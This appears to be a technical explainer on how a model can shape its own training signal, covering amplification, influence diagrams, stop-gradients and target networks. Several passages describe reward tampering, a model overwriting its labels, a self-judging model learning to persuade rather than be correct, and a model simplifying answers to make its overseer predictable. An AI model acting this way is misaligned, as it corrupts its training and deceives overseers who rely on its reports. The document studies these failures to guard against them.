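# Frozen copies, target networks and decoupled approval: stopping a model from shaping its own training signal

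## How a model comes to influence its own training signal

A training procedure repeatedly compares a model's outputs with a standard, such as a set of correct labels or a score, and makes small changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that later outputs do better by that standard. In the textbook case, people label a set of photographs before training begins, and the model cannot alter the labels. In some training schemes, however, the model can influence the standard, either because copies of it help produce the labels or scores from which it learns, or because its actions can affect the people and machines that record them. Several techniques reduce or remove this influence, and they differ in which source of it they address.

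### An example loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training scheme for tasks too hard for a person to perform or judge alone. In one of its examples, a person has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. The person splits the question into smaller ones about what each design costs, whom it serves and what could go wrong. Copies of the model answer these, and the person weighs the answers to reach a verdict. The model is then trained to give the same verdict from the original question alone. Copies of this slightly better model are used for the next question.

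At the start the model answers at random, so the person in effect works alone, and the model learns whatever the person can answer unaided. Those simple answers then help the person with somewhat harder questions. The person with copies stays a little ahead of the model by itself, and the model, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "chases this moving target". The target moves because the model does. (In their experiments a hand-written program stood in for the person, and a running average of the model answered the subquestions.)

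The model under training is the policy, a rule with weights θ that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. The training signal consists of the labels, targets, rewards or approval scores used to compute the policy's updates. The overseer is whatever produces that signal, whether a person, a model, or a person helped by models. An amplified overseer is a person, or a stand-in for one, who answers or judges with the help of copies of the policy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers with access to a model M, and describes a scheme that repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M), so M helps produce its own training targets.

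It matters which copy of the model helps produce the training signal. A current copy has the weights of the present training step. A frozen copy has weights from an earlier step, which stay fixed until the next refresh, if there is one. An averaged copy has a running average of past weights, θ̄, updated at each step by the rule θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ, where θ is the current weights. With τ = 1 the averaged copy is the current one, and with τ = 0 it keeps its starting weights. In practice, τ is small, so that the copy lags behind the policy.

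### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers often draw a causal influence diagram to show whether an agent has anything to gain by influencing its training signal. The nodes are variables. Square decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, diamond utility nodes for what it maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node means that the agent has that information when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a cycle, so a feedback loop is drawn with separate nodes for each round.

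In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The agent must be able to influence X, and X must affect its utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by making opinions more extreme. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, there is no longer an arrow from changed opinions to utility, so the system has no incentive to control the user's opinions.

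An arrow in a diagram means only that one variable can depend on another, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams only to rule incentives out, not to establish that they exist. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is. Despite these limits, the notation is still used. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses it to state its problem.

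What a causal influence diagram shows about a model's incentives also depends on what the modeller treats as the decision. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) models a form of amplification in which earlier systems answer the subquestions, a person combines their answers into a label, and a new system earns utility for matching it. No arrow runs from the new system's answer to the label, so the diagram shows no incentive to influence the label. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, treats the whole policy as the decision for agents whose actions a user can override. If the decision in the amplification diagram is also the whole policy, and current copies of the new system answer the subquestions, a path runs from the policy through the subanswers and the label to the utility. Each diagram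 is correct for its choice of decision, but which one predicts what a model learns depends on how the training procedure assigns credit.

### Five paths of influence

A model's influence on its training signal can take five paths.

- The parameter path runs from the policy's current weights to the signal, because a copy with those weights computes it. If an update leads the transit model to underestimate building costs, the copies that advise the person underestimate them too, and the next label comes out too low.
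- The channel path runs from an executed action, one the policy really takes, through the world to the feedback that is on record. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might, in a hypothetical case from the reward-tampering paper, install an update of its own that fixes its reward at the maximum.
- The persuasion path runs from the content of an output to the overseer's judgement of that same output. A wrong cost estimate earns a high grade because it reads well.
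- The inheritance path runs from this round's policy to later training signals, because the policy becomes part of the next overseer. A model that habitually plays down flood risk goes on to advise the person who labels its successor's training questions.
- The selection path works over many updates, through a choice among whole training runs or learners, even when no single update rewards the influence. A company trains many recommenders side by side and keeps replacing the worst with copies of the best, which favours any recommender that has made its own users easier to predict.

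Misuse of the channel path is called tampering, which means changing the feedback the learner receives instead of doing what the feedback was meant to reward. A learner can tamper with the code that computes the reward, the people whose feedback trains that code, or the readings the code takes as input. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues developed a formal model of this corrupted feedback and a platform for testing it.

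The parameter and inheritance paths both go through copies, but they operate on different timescales. A frozen copy closes the parameter path until it is refreshed, when the overseer inherits whatever the policy has learned in the meantime. An averaged copy passes on the same changes gradually. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a case from self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra information. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a slowly averaged teacher (τ = 0.05) shortened the model's responses and reduced its performance more than a teacher fixed at the initial weights. The paper's interpretation is that training made the model more confident, which then made the teacher even more confident.

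### Unstable learning and unwanted incentives

Two different troubles can arise in these loops, and a cure for one may do nothing for the other.

Instability needs no reward for influence at all. Suppose that the model holds a single number θ, its estimate of some cost, and that a person who consults a current copy always answers a + bθ. Each update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards that answer:

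θ ← θ + α(a + bθ − θ)

The estimate can settle only at a fixed point, a value that training no longer changes on average, which here is a/(1 − b). Each update multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − α(1 − b). With α = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 and the estimate settles. If b = 1.1, so that the person slightly exaggerates whatever the copy reports, the factor is 1.01 and the distance doubles about every seventy updates, without limit. This happens because the target moves with the estimate, and faster, even though nothing in the procedure favours a large estimate. Freezing the copy for a while changes how θ moves but not the fixed point, so it cannot repair a loop whose fixed point is wrong.

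*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, similarly separates the stability of the loop over time from the quality of the signal at any one moment.

An incentive is a kind of behaviour that the training procedure reinforces, whether or not the designer wanted it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the word more broadly and say an incentive is present when a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. These distinctions are useful because changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the task and the measure of success stay the same.

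An unwanted incentive can shape a model even when training looks stable. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter language model answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and train to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou then checked the answers against a key that was never used in training. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. Training did not diverge, and acceptance held near 0.9 when Zhou extended it to five rounds. The gap was this large in large part because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing written reasoning. With reasoning restored, the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to roughly 0.1.

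Two of Zhou's controls show where the inflation came from. The inflation vanished when Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of using the judge's verdict as the reward, so the judge's verdict had reinforced the misleading answers. Zhou also showed the policy's wrong answers from before and after a round of training to a judge that kept its original weights. This judge accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. Because its weights had not changed, the increase came from changes in the answers. This is the persuasion path, and a frozen judge is as vulnerable to it as a current one.

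### The stop-gradient

Most training code already contains a partial safeguard called a stop-gradient. A network learns from a gradient, the list of derivatives that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. When the target depends on the same weights as the prediction, training can reduce the error by moving the prediction towards the target or by moving the target towards the prediction. A stop-gradient removes the second option from the gradient calculation. In JAX, a machine learning library, the stop-gradient function returns its input unchanged but treats it as a constant during differentiation.

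Mikulik and Hessel, in *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model estimates the value of a situation, meaning the reward to expect from there on, as a weighted sum of three features, with weights (0.1, −0.1, 0). A situation with features (1, 2, −1) is followed by a reward of 1 and a situation with features (2, 1, 0). The model values the first at −0.1 and the second at 0.1. The target for the first estimate is the reward plus the second estimate, 1.1, which leaves a gap of 1.2. The derivatives of the squared gap differ according to whether the target counts as a constant, and so does the result of a step of size 0.01 against them:

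| | Derivatives | New prediction | New target | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flows through the target | (2.4, −2.4, 2.4) | −0.052 | 1.076 | 1.128 |
| Target treated as a constant | (−2.4, −4.8, 2.4) | 0.044 | 1.196 | 1.152 |

The full gradient narrows the gap by moving the prediction toward the target and also lowering the target, which amounts to making the test easier. The stopped gradient leaves out the effect on the target. But the target still moves, from 1.1 to 1.196, because the updated weights also compute it. Stopping the gradient removes the loop from the derivative but leaves it in the training process. The cost estimate with b = 1.1 is unstable for the same reason, since each update treats the person's answer as a constant.

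In the transit example, the stop-gradient needs no extra code because the person's verdict reaches the model as a finished training example, with no derivative attached. Other methods impose it in the code. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as both teacher and student, with a worked demonstration in the teacher's prompt, and differentiates only the student's side.

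*Partial Agency*, an essay on AI alignment, extends the argument from weights to data. A supervised learner could give a slightly worse answer now to make a later question much easier. The update on the first question would penalise the worse answer, and the update on the later question would reinforce whatever answered it well, with no special credit for whatever made it easy. The essay concedes that the manipulation could still take hold by chance if the same parts of the network both made the later question easier and answered it well. In the comments, Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which training happens to produce a model that itself aims for a low recorded loss and, once capable enough, overwrites the label in the computer's memory. Another commenter thought this unlikely because training would find simpler goals sooner. The exchange did not settle the matter. A stop-gradient does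 not address this case, because it limits what an update reinforces, not what a trained model can do.

A stop-gradient can lead a forecaster to accurate forecasts even when those forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose that investors read a forecast p that a company will fail, and that their reaction makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome, counted as 1 for failure and 0 for survival. The expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p, so a forecaster that took its whole influence into account would announce certain failure. Its expected penalty would be 0.20, although the true probability of failure would be only 0.8. The accurate forecast, p = 0.6, has a higher expected penalty of 0.24. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when forecasts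 affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. Training with a stop-gradient instead moves p towards 0.3 + 0.5p until it settles at 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove that such training settles near accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. If there are several accurate forecasts, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which one training reaches, so the result can still be an accurate forecast of a disaster that the forecast helped to cause.

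A stop-gradient's protection also depends on the learning method. Reinforcement learning often uses a policy gradient, which makes an output more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The reward enters this calculation as a plain number, and no derivative passes through it. But the reward is higher whenever the output altered the feedback channel or persuaded the grader, and the update reinforces that behaviour. A stop-gradient therefore doesn't stop the model from learning to do either. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a policy gradient would restore their forecaster's incentive to steer outcomes, and they connect the stop-gradient with decoupled approval, a method that asks the overseer about a different action from the one executed. An outer search also restores the incentive. If engineers try many learning algorithms and keep those with the lowest total loss, the search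 favours algorithms that exploit their influence on later data, even when every update within each run uses a stop-gradient.

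## The target network in deep Q-learning

In the unstable cost estimate above, the target moved whenever the estimate did. Researchers had the same problem when they began training neural networks to play video games by reinforcement learning. They usually address it with a target network, a lagged copy of the network used only to compute targets. Theorists have studied target networks in detail, which makes them a good example of how lag affects a training loop.

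### Q-values and bootstrapped targets

An agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then always chooses the best action. An agent that knew the true Q-values could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

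Q-learning estimates these values from experience. It uses the fact that a Q-value should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After each transition it moves Q(s, a) some way towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose that a move in a game earns 1 point, that γ is 0.99, and that the learner values the best next move at 10. The target is then 10.9, and if the learner had valued the first move at 8, it raises that estimate. Only the 1 point is an observation. The other 9.9 comes from the learner's own estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping. This is an instance of the parameter path.

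If the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every state and action, Q-learning converges under standard conditions. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a network Q(s, a; θ), in which a change of weights that raises one estimate usually raises others too, including those that go into the targets. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues gave their deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learned to play Atari games, a second set of weights θ⁻ for the targets:

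y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

While θ⁻ stays fixed, training is close to ordinary supervised learning with fixed labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the target network as a way to turn one coupled problem into a sequence of supervised ones. Some newer algorithms do without a target network, but *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) describes it as still standard in methods that learn values.

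### Copying and averaging

DQN updates its target network by copying θ into θ⁻ every K steps, for instance every 1,000, and keeps θ⁻ fixed in between. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced a softer rule for agents whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces. Its target network is an averaged copy that moves a small fraction τ of the way toward the trained network after every step.

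The rate τ is easier to understand as a length of time. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − τ of the old average, so after n steps the original weights make up (1 − τ)ⁿ of it. At τ = 0.001, newer weights make up half of the average after 693 steps and about 63% after 1,000, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In general, they reach 63% after about 1/τ steps. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater robot to follow pipelines, uses τ = 0.005, so its target networks lag by roughly 200 steps.

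At τ = 0.001, the weights averaged into the target network have a mean age of about 1,000 steps. A periodic copy with K = 2,000 has the same mean age, but its age climbs from zero to 2,000 steps and then resets, so the targets jump at each refresh instead of changing gradually as they do with averaging. Both methods delay the spread of reward information from one state to the states before it, and *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* noted that this could slow learning.

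### A loop that lag cannot cure

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fits on a few lines. State A leads to state B. The learner has a single weight w, and it values A at w and B at 2w. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. Suppose that training only ever updates the value of A. The target for A is γ times the value of B, or 2γw, and a step of size α gives

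w ← w + α(2γw − w)

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each step multiplies w by 1.08. The learner raises A towards B, but both values depend on w, so B rises twice as much.

Suppose instead that a frozen copy w⁻ computes the target. If w = w⁻ = 1 at the start, the target stays at 1.8 until the refresh, and after n steps w has reached 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ. The refresh then raises the target, and w starts rising again.

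| Weight that computes the target | w after 10 steps | w after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 2.16 | about 2,200 |
| Copy refreshed every 10 steps | 1.52 | about 66 |
| Copy refreshed every 100 steps | 1.52 | 1.80 |

In the last row, w still diverges, but the table stops at 100 steps, too early to show it. Each further refresh multiplies w by 1.8 again, so it reaches about 357 after 1,000 steps. An averaged copy behaves the same way. With τ = 0.005, w eventually doubles about every 187 steps, compared with every nine steps without a copy. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise conclude that the copying period slows the divergence but does not stop it.

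Whether w grows depends on the choice of data as much as on the shared weight. If B leads back to itself, then an update at B pulls 2w towards 1.8w, which shrinks w. With γ = 0.9, w shrinks overall once more than two thirds of the updates are at B. An agent that learned from its own path would spend most of its time in B, so w would not grow out of control. Data from another policy, or an unrepresentative sample, can contain too few updates at B to prevent that growth. Researchers call the combination of such off-policy data with bootstrapping and shared weights the deadly triad, because the three together can make values grow without limit.

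When van Hasselt and colleagues gave the example a second adjustable weight, its values rose sharply but then returned to zero instead of diverging. They then tested whether real networks behave this way, running 336 combinations of settings three times on each of 57 Atari games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. When the current network computed its own targets, 61% of runs produced estimates above that bound. The variants that took their target values from a separate network were the most stable. No run diverged without limit, and estimates that had passed a million often came back below 100. However, adding weights did not help as it had in the example, and larger networks exceeded the bound more often than smaller ones.

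Part of the improvement came from reducing overestimation. The maximum in y tends to pick actions whose values the network overestimates, so targets come out too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore also tried a variant in which the copy chose the next action and the current network supplied its value. This reduces overestimation, but the values don't lag behind the current network, and 33% of the variant's runs exceeded the bound. Overestimation and the moving target both contributed to the instability.

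### Why the fixed points stay where they were

The target network's lag does not add or remove fixed points. At a fixed point, neither the learner nor the copy changes any more on average. With periodic copying, the copy equals the learner at each refresh, and they remain equal if the learner then stops changing. With averaging, a copy that no longer changes satisfies θ⁻ = (1 − τ)θ⁻ + τθ, which gives θ⁻ = θ for any τ above zero. In both cases, replacing θ⁻ with θ in the learner's fixed-point condition gives the condition for Q-learning without a copy.

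The argument requires the copy to keep updating. Suppose a person consults a copy of the cost model and answers 1 + 0.5θ⁻. The fixed point is 2, but if the copy stays frozen at zero, the learner settles at 1. It has learned only how the person responds to the original copy's advice. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves the corresponding result for Q-learning. When τ is exactly zero, the learner and the copy do not in general both reach the solution, even in cases where every sufficiently small positive τ works.

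*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) examines how economists and machine learning researchers infer people's rewards from records of their choices, a task for which some methods also bootstrap. Kang proves that if the learner fits its targets completely before every refresh, the method with a target network becomes identical to approximate value iteration, an older algorithm that alternates between computing targets and fitting them. Kang writes that target networks stabilise the updates "but do not change their destination". That destination is a set of estimates that agrees with its own targets as well as the model allows, and it differs from the true values if the model cannot represent them.

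Kang also warns that the updates may never reach a fixed point. In a version of the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and 99% of the data from A, fitting completely between refreshes multiplies w by about 1.94 each time. A large neural network may also have many fixed points. Lag doesn't change them, but it alters the path training takes and so may affect which one it reaches.

Some remedies for instability do change the fixed point. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that several otherwise divergent algorithms converge when they combine a target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They converge to fixed points of the penalised problem. In the two-state example, adding a penalty of w² to the squared error halves the result of each complete fit, so a refresh multiplies w by 0.9 instead of 1.8. With zero rewards,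 the fixed point stays at zero. But if the step from A to B gave a reward of 1, the penalty would move the fixed point from −1.25 to 5, with no contribution from the target network's lag.

### When lag stabilises a loop

A lagged target network cannot stop the w and 2w example from diverging, but it clearly helps on Atari. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) explained part of the difference in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. They looked at training only at the moments when the target network is refreshed, and treated everything the learner does between refreshes as one large update to the target network. The effect of this update depends on whether the step size shrinks during training.

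If the step size shrinks towards zero, as many convergence proofs require, a target network brings no gain in the long run. A fixed number of ever smaller steps hardly moves the learner away from the copy, so the copy is effectively current. If the step size stays above zero, as it often does in practice, refreshing the copy rarely enough can make a divergent procedure converge. Fellows and colleagues attribute this to better conditioning. With many weights, small steps adjust some combinations of weights much faster than others, and holding the target fixed between refreshes gives the slower ones time to catch up before the target changes. This convergence guarantee assumes that the process would settle if every fit ran to completion, which is not true of the w and 2w example.

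They tested the prediction on a standard counterexample by Baird, in which all rewards are zero and the model can represent the right answer. With a step size of 0.01 and γ of 0.99, ordinary updates diverged. Refreshing the target network every 5 or 10 steps only slowed the divergence, while periods of 500 steps or more led to convergence. Because the step size is constant, noise in real data would keep the learner hovering near the fixed point, at a distance that depends on the step size.

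Fellows and colleagues also describe penalties that are zero whenever the learner and the copy agree, so they stabilise training without shifting the fixed points. The two-state example shows their limits too. Just after a refresh, the penalty is zero and w moves away from zero. If the steps are small, nothing brings w back before the next refresh.

Lee gives an exact account for linear Q-learning, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. One extreme is ordinary Q-learning with a current copy, and the other is a complete fit before each refresh. Lee shows that periodic copying runs from the first to the second as the period grows. Either extreme can be stable while the other is not, which leaves four cases. The cost estimate is simple enough to show all of them. When the person answers a + bθ⁻ and the copy is refreshed every m steps, the distance from the fixed point changes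 at each refresh by the factor

b + (1 − α)ᵐ(1 − b)

and the estimate settles if this factor lies between −1 and 1. A negative b describes a person who overcorrects, answering lower the higher the copy's estimate is.

| Step size α | b | Factor with a current copy | Factor after a complete fit | What settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Both |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 | Only the complete fit |
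| 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.75 | −1.5 | Only the current copy |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | Neither |

Lag is harmful with the overcorrecting person in the third row. A current copy picks up each small change at once, and the person's corrections shrink. With a long freeze, the learner follows one exaggerated correction all the way, and the next correction is larger still. The learner settles here with any refresh period up to 15 steps and diverges with any longer one. Periods between the extremes can also behave differently from both. With α = 1.5 and b = −1.5, the learner settles at neither extreme but does settle when the copy is refreshed every second step, with a factor of −0.875. Lee notes such possibilities for Q-learning in general, so stability at both extremes does not guarantee stability at every period in between.

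For averaged copies, Lee proves that a sufficiently small positive τ works if the complete fit passes the stability test and the step size is small enough for learning from a fixed target. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to a geometrically averaged form of periodic copying. These results for linear models help explain why target networks help in deep learning, but an engineer can't use them to determine which period a particular network needs.

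### The price of old targets

When training is already stable, a lagging copy mostly slows learning. For Q-learning with a table, Lee's formulas give the worst-case rate at which errors shrink when every entry is updated at every step, without noise. For γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, 1,000 steps with a copy refreshed at every step reduce the error to about 37% of its initial size. If the copy stays frozen for those 1,000 steps, the error is still 99% of its initial size, because the learner spends most of the steps fitting targets it has already matched.

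Noise is still a reason to wait between refreshes, since a learner that takes more samples against the same targets can average out more of the noise. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, worked out the best compromise for Q-values stored in a table. If E is the error at one refresh and η is the inaccuracy of the fit that follows, the expected error at the next refresh is at most γE + η. Early in training, E is large and a rough fit is good enough. Later, when E is small, the same η would prevent further progress, so the fits have to become more accurate, which requires longer periods between refreshes.

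Weissmann and colleagues prove that a constant period between refreshes wastes samples, and that the period should grow in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n is the number of refreshes. At γ = 0.99 it would double about every 103 refreshes. In their experiments with a small grid world and a simulated lunar lander, short constant periods sometimes failed altogether, medium ones learned quickly and then stalled, and long ones learned slowly but succeeded. The correct Q-values are the only fixed point of the exact problem under every schedule, so the schedule affects how quickly and how noisily learning approaches them.

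Pleiss and colleagues describe the general dilemma as a trade-off between stability and recency. To measure how stale the copy becomes, they tracked DQN on four small Atari-like games. In 97.8% of snapshots taken between two refreshes, the learner's weights were closer to the next target network than the existing target network's weights were, and on average they were about a third closer. The learner's current network is therefore a good guide to future targets, even though targets computed directly from it are unstable.

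Their method uses the preview to choose which past transitions to train on. It draws more than it needs and keeps those for which the copy and the current network agree best about the update. The copy still computes every target. On ten Atari games, the median gain in peak score was 38%, and running time rose by less than 4%. The method gives the current weights back a small part of the influence that the copy had removed, since they now help decide which transitions the learner trains on.

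### From value estimates to overseers

An overseer who relies on copies of the policy is similar to the target y, which combines an outside observation with the learner's own estimates. Lag, whether from a frozen copy or an averaged one as in the iterated amplification experiments, will probably stabilize some of these loops, destabilize a few and slow learning in most. It will not correct a shared mistake. Suppose the person in the transit example should answer 1 + 0.5θ, but overlooks land prices and answers 0.8 + 0.5θ. The estimate then settles at 1.6 instead of 2, whether the advice comes from a current, an averaged or a regularly refreshed copy.

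Mnih and colleagues added the target network to stabilize training, not to deal with incentives. Q-learning already applies a stop-gradient to the target y, with or without a copy of the network, but y still moved and training became unstable.

The reward r enters the target directly from the recorded feedback, so the target network has no effect on it. Suppose an agent discovers an action that permanently fixes its recorded reward at 1. With γ = 0.99, the value of that action satisfies Q = 1 + 0.99Q, which gives 100 with or without a target network. If the estimate starts at zero and the learner fits its targets completely between refreshes, the estimate rises to 1, then 1.99, and passes 50 at the 69th refresh. If the agent's options that don't involve tampering are all worth less than 100, it will eventually prefer tampering, and the target network only affects how long that takes.

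## Iterated amplification with averaged or earlier copies in the overseer

A target network in Q-learning supplies only a single number, the estimated value of the next state, whereas a lagged copy in iterated amplification answers the subquestions from which the overseer builds a label. Christiano and colleagues used an averaged copy for this in 2018. Other versions of amplification use a finished model from an earlier round, and Google DeepMind has proposed a similar arrangement for judging new systems.

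### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic problems with known answers. In one of them, the model sees a permutation, a rule that moves each of 64 items to its own position. It has to say where an item ends up after k applications of the rule, for any k below 64. To find where an item is after eight steps, for example, the overseer asks the model where it is after four, and then where an item at that position goes in four more. For an odd number of steps, the overseer adds one step, which it looks up in the rule itself. These lookups are always correct, so they tie the labels to the real permutation.

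With a hand-written program in the role of the human overseer, H, four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered sampled questions with the model's help, and the system recorded every subquestion, subanswer and conclusion.
2. A second network, the human predictor H′, learned from these records to imitate H's decisions.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with the model's help.
4. The model learned, by supervised learning, to give the same answers directly.

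H′ is used to save the person's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve the problems. But it has to keep learning, because the model's subanswers change as the model improves, and H′ has to predict how H would react to the new ones.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k steps? | Two journeys of half the length | 7,000 |
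| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t along one-way links? | Find the first stop, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |
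| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0 and with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Supervised learning from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the same tasks with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H and at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning. Generating the labels roughly doubled the computation per question.

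Accuracy spread from easy questions to hard ones. H could square or cube a permutation with lookups alone, so the model soon received correct labels for two and three steps, regardless of its earlier answers. Once it had learned those, the labels for four to seven steps became reliable, and so on. At each level, the overseer was slightly less accurate than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once, and the model was always less accurate than the overseer it imitated.

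H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The problems grew harder each time the model matched at least 85% of its labels, but Christiano and colleagues left question marks out of that count because they are easy to predict. If they had counted them, a model in such a loop could have answered every hard question with a question mark, received question marks as labels, matched them perfectly and moved on to harder problems without learning anything.

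### The averaged copy

Christiano and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used a running average of the model, rather than the current version, to answer the subquestions. The average had a horizon of 1,000 batches, by analogy with the target network. Early experiments had suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not materially slow learning. A training run lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so the horizon covered at most 1% of it, which may be why the delay had so little effect.

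The evidence for averaging is thin. The paper gives no figures for those early experiments and reports no ablation (a comparison run without averaging). The results show that amplification works on these tasks with an averaged copy, but not how much worse a current copy would have done, or whether a horizon of 100 or 10,000 batches would have been better.

The need for an averaged or earlier copy probably differed between tasks. In permutation powering, the labels for eight steps depend on the answers for four, but not the reverse, so changes can circulate only because all the answers share one set of weights. In shortest path, the dependence is itself circular. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H asks the model the same question and compares the reply with an alternative, either a second reply from the model or a random neighbour of x. If both are neighbours of x, H keeps the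 one that is closer to y according to the model's distance estimates, which depend on the model's answers about first stops. This is close to Q-learning, so the analogy with a target network fits best here.

The averaged copy slows the model's influence on its own labels through its parameters, but doesn't eliminate it. In these experiments, nothing rewarded the model for influencing its labels, and H applied fixed rules that the model's answers could not change. The experiments therefore tested stability and could reveal little about unwanted incentives. They also couldn't show whether people can split up real problems. When Christiano and Amodei announced the work for OpenAI, they expected later versions to include feedback from actual people.

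### One finished generation at a time

Amplification can also keep the training target fixed while a model trains. In Everitt and colleagues' 2019 influence diagram, a finished system X_k answers the subquestions while its successor X_{k+1} trains. X_{k+1} becomes the helper for X_{k+2} only after its own training is over. Christiano had proposed a scheme of this kind, called ALBA, in 2016. A person trains a weak agent by giving it feedback. Copies of that agent then form part of a more capable overseer, which gives feedback to the next agent, and so on. Each agent learns to maximise only its next reward, so any foresight has to come from the overseer's judgement.

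A separate generation is like a target network whose refresh period is a whole training run. It closes the parameter path until the run ends. If the new transit model starts to underestimate building costs halfway through, the labels don't change, so training on them pushes its estimates back up.

The drawback is that each generation can go only one level beyond the last. In permutation powering, the overseer alone can handle up to three steps. With a finished model that can handle three steps, it can reach seven, and after that 15, 31 and 63, so the full task takes five generations. A continuously updated model goes through the same levels but can start learning each level before it has perfected the one below.

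With separate generations, a new model can still inherit mistakes from the finished model that helps to label its training data. The finished model no longer changes, so somebody has to notice a mistake and retrain. In the continuous version, the model may still correct a mistake about short journeys later in the run, and the correction then spreads to the longer ones.

### Imitating the overseer and being rewarded by it

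So far the model has learned by imitation. The overseer answers the question without seeing the model's answer, so the label is the same whatever the model says, and the model gains nothing by writing persuasively. It learns to say what the overseer would have said, including any mistakes.

Imitation with a current copy still lets a model influence its own training signal. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger describes how a model that cared about its later losses might make its subanswers simpler and less useful, so that the person who consults it would be easier to predict. For example, the transit model could answer every question about cost by saying that the two designs cost about the same. The person's verdicts would then be less detailed and easier for the model to match. Ordinary supervised updates don't reinforce this behavior, since each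 one treats the label as a constant, but a model that had somehow come to plan across updates could do it. An averaged copy delays the benefit to the model, and a finished earlier generation removes it within the run because the person is consulting a different model.

When the model is trained with reward, however, it can learn to persuade the overseer. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications designers would learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train the model to maximise it. The overseer then grades answers that the model has written, so the model can learn to persuade it whichever copy it uses, as Zhou's test with a frozen judge showed.

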